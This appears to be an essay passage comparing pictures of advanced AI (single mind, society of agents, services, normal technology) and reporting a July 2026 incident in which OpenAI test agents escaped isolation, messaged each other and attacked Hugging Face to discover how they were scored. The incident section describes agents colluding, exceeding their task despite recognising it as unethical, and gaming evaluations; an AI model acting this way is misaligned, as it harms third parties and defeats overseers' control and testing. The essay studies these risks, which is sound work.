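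*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement could run through a whole research organisation of agents, people, automatic tests and computers, rather than one machine that rewrites itself overnight. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that there will be one great step when AI reaches human level, and think a series of large changes across science and technology may be more likely. That would still be very fast by historical standards, so people could have little time to adjust, as the images suggest, even if the change doesn't come in a single moment.

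### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents on security exercises. The agents included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Errors in the test made some of the exercises impossible.

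*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study conducted on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examines what happened next. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

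The agents were apparently trying to find out how the test scored them. They had already worked out the answers that would count as proof of success, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a checker to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. No such checker existed, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

This is hard to reconcile with a robot uprising, since none of the accounts below involves hatred of people. OpenAI called the actions an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of the agents' aim, since they could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, though a model's stated reasons may not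 be what caused its behavior.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, so it seems too generous to call it an innocent misunderstanding. One reason the agents gave was that they wanted to help their "peers". But a model trained on human stories might write about comradeship whether or not anything like it affected its choices.

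The way the agents were scored probably contributed. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises an article in *Fortune*, reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, and two colleagues found that an agent got the same failing score whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure earns 0, and an agent with an impossible task has a 5 percent chance of cheating undetected. Cheating then earns 0.05 points on average, compared with 0 for admitting defeat. With a 0.06-point penalty for getting caught, cheating would earn 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.06, or slightly less than 0. That penalty would be enough to make honesty score better in this example, but it would also reward agents for hiding their cheating better.

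The 1,200 agents were more united than one might expect of separate programs. One handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest. Of the 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. But they duplicated work, broke shared tools and sometimes quarrelled, so they were far from a single mind following one plan.

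People regained control, partly by luck. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but think some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. This was not "loss of control" as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because people still had a way to stop the agents. But that is not very reassuring if nobody can explain what stopped most of them.

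The investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the questions and dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They did not examine the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* described the attack as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found, and attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

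On November 16, California sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these cases public. These were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was "a major warning shot".

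### The argument that there will be no single mind

In March 2026, four months before the attack, three researchers from a Google team argued that people were waiting for the wrong kind of machine. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe the usual singularity as "a single, titanic mind" that raises itself to godlike intelligence. They call this vision "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". Their argument goes roughly like this:

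1. Intelligence is social. What we call human intelligence already belongs to groups, because no individual could rediscover everything a culture knows.
2. AI models that reason at length get better answers by simulating a debate.
3. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways for minds to work together and not from better individual brains.
4. The next leap will therefore come from a growing society of people and AI agents, and intelligence will grow "like a city".

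The vision they reject simplifies what Vinge and Kurzweil wrote. They cite Vinge for the singularity and Kurzweil for the godlike mind, but Vinge's essay also allowed for superhuman intelligence to arise from networks or from teams of people and computers, and Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines.

The claim that intelligence is social is true of how people come to know things. In one example, a Sumerian scribe keeps accounts of grain without understanding the economy that depends on them. But knowledge that many people produced can end up in one place. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, and a single copy can then use what it learned with no society around it. People also form teams because each person has limited time and memory. A machine with fewer limits may gain less from colleagues, and in chess a single program would beat any committee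 of grandmasters.

The evidence about simulated debate comes from a study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' reasoning contained different voices that questioned and corrected each other. Other models did this more when training rewarded them only for correct answers, and encouraging conversation made reasoning more accurate. This suggests that it helps a model to argue with itself. It is weaker evidence for a society of minds, because all the voices come from one model, work on one task and end in one answer. Evans and colleagues write that reasoning is social "even when it occurs within a single mind", so a godlike machine could also think this way.

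Their history fits some cases better than others. Writing, law and bureaucracy did let groups do what no member could do alone. Primates fit less well, because the research they cite links larger social groups to larger brains, so individual brains improved along with social life. Evolution also faced limits that engineers don't. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and no animal can copy its brain. So even if apes and people could advance only through collectives, machines might have other ways to advance.

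The argument also depends on AI developing as earlier leaps in intelligence did, so "almost certainly" is too strong for its conclusion. Evans and colleagues go on to say that an intelligence explosion is "already here" in these internal debates and in groups of agents, but they use the term much more loosely than Good did. They also see "embryonic glimpses" of the future in Moltbook, although researchers found that the agents there hardly ever argued.

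A better reason to expect many agents is economic. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies have an incentive to combine cheaper, specialised ones. To write a financial report, one agent might find the company's filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trend and a fourth combine the results. None of them could write the report alone. If enough skills were combined in this way, general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that individually lack it, which they call "patchwork AGI".

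Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, similarly expected a continuous transition to a world of many interacting intelligences, shaped more by their interactions than by their individual traits. *Holos* (2026) also describes AGI as a property of a whole ecosystem of agents. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people and list four ways to reach it: larger models, new kinds of AI, collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. Several of these could happen at once, so a single very powerful model might also belong to a very large collective.

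### When many agents behave like one

Many agents may be less varied than the same number of people, because they are often copies of one model and share its faults. Suppose the retailer with the faulty phone chargers uses three more agents to check the first one's work, and each has a 10 percent chance of overlooking the folder of unread complaints. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it in one case in a thousand. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three may overlook it in nearly one case in ten.

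In the July attack, agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. The investigators' analysis tools also used models similar to those in the attack, and the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them. Copies are less likely to work against each other, which Tomašev and colleagues count as an advantage, but if a group of copies is pursuing something harmful, there may be no dissenter to raise the alarm.

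A group can also be an agent. A company can sign contracts and follow a strategy for decades while its staff come and go. Evans and colleagues accept that it can act in ways no member fully controls. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when it makes sense to treat a group as one agent, and notes that the group may need neither a leader nor a common goal. A jazz band, for example, can improvise without a conductor. Someone who watches for a single mind might therefore miss a group that behaves like one. People who expect one powerful agent could be partly right even if that agent consists of thousands of programs.

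A group of agents can also cause harm without a plan. The retailer might divide the first agent's work among three agents. One moves long messages to a separate folder to keep the inbox tidy, another adds a required field to the web form to collect better data, and the third reports the number of open complaints to the manager. Each follows its instructions, and the complaints about burning chargers disappear as before.

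*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same gap on a larger scale, where every agent in a group passes its own safety check but the group has abilities that no check covered. It might also be hard to tell when such a group has become generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that regularly solve problems their members can't solve alone. They think the change could be gradual, but a new program that was much better at dividing tasks among the agents might also bring it about suddenly.

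### What each picture prepares people for

"Comprehensive AI Services", which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019, is one of several alternatives to the pictures of a single mind and a society of agents. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many services, each with a limited task, than from one general agent. This is appealing because a service that translates a document and stops would gain little by resisting being switched off. But the July attack exposes a weakness in the idea. Each agent had a limited task, yet hundreds of them tried to complete it by attacking another company.

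In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. The copies have no bodies and can work separately or together, so the image is both plural and unified. It avoids some of the errors of film but introduces others, because a country has borders, interests and perhaps an army, and a genius is still a kind of person. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should make of such a country if it suddenly appeared, which leads naturally to questions of power and defence.

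In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because hospitals, schools and companies change slowly. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a real possibility. The July attack doesn't refute this view, since OpenAI's remedies, such as better isolation and monitoring, are ordinary computer security. But unlike electricity, an AI system has recruited hundreds of helpers to find out how someone was testing it, and slow adoption by hospitals does little to limit what agents do inside an AI company.

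In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans instead compared large AI models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which are cultural and social technologies that help people use what others know. On this view, it is a mistake to think of a model as an intelligent agent. Evans also co-wrote the paper on the next intelligence explosion, in which he and his colleagues expect the explosion to come from "socially intelligent minds", most of them non-biological. In both papers, a model's knowledge comes from society, but the two lead readers to expect very different things of the model.

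Supporters of these pictures recommend some of the policies in the table. The rest are policies that someone who accepted the picture would have most reason to support.

| Picture | Risks that stand out | Policies that seem important | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single mind** | One system that nobody can stop | Test or delay the most powerful models | Harm from many weaker systems |
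| **Society of agents** | Collusion, shared faults, nobody responsible | Test groups, restrict how agents communicate, record who owns them | One model that is dangerous alone |
| **AI services** | Harmful combinations of useful services | Keep tasks and permissions narrow | Drastic methods for a narrow task |
| **Country of geniuses** | Misuse by states, concentration of power | Protect models and chips, plan for national security | Uneven ability and everyday accidents |
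| **Normal technology** | Accidents, misuse, unfair decisions | Make institutions resilient, improve ordinary safety rules | Change that is faster than institutions |
| **Cultural technology** | Distorted information, control over knowledge | Rules on training data, support for authors and journalists | Systems that act without a user |

Evans and colleagues want AI systems to work within institutions, as judges and lawyers do in a court. Governments would use some systems to check others, for example to find out whether a company's hiring program discriminates. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets for agents that are sealed off from the internet and the financial system, with people approving important actions before they take effect. Both ideas depend on the checks being independent. If an AI judge and defendant were copies of one model, the judge would provide little independent check.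 Environments meant to be sealed can also turn out not to be, as happened with OpenAI's agents.

Evans and colleagues also complain that people who expect a single mind will support policies to prevent "a technology that may never exist". This is a fair warning about money and attention, but many of those policies would also be useful if AI takes other forms. A company that tests a powerful model before release also learns something about the thousands of copies that customers will run. Better accident reporting would help in nearly all these scenarios. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehavior back to the training that may have caused it.

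The pictures conflict most over whether to slow AI development. A government that expects one uncontrollable mind within a few years has a strong reason to stop the largest training projects. If AI is a normal technology, stopping them would delay useful medicines and software for little gain in safety. If AI is a network of many agents, the case for stopping is mixed, because a halt would keep stronger agents from joining the network but would not stop existing ones from combining their skills.
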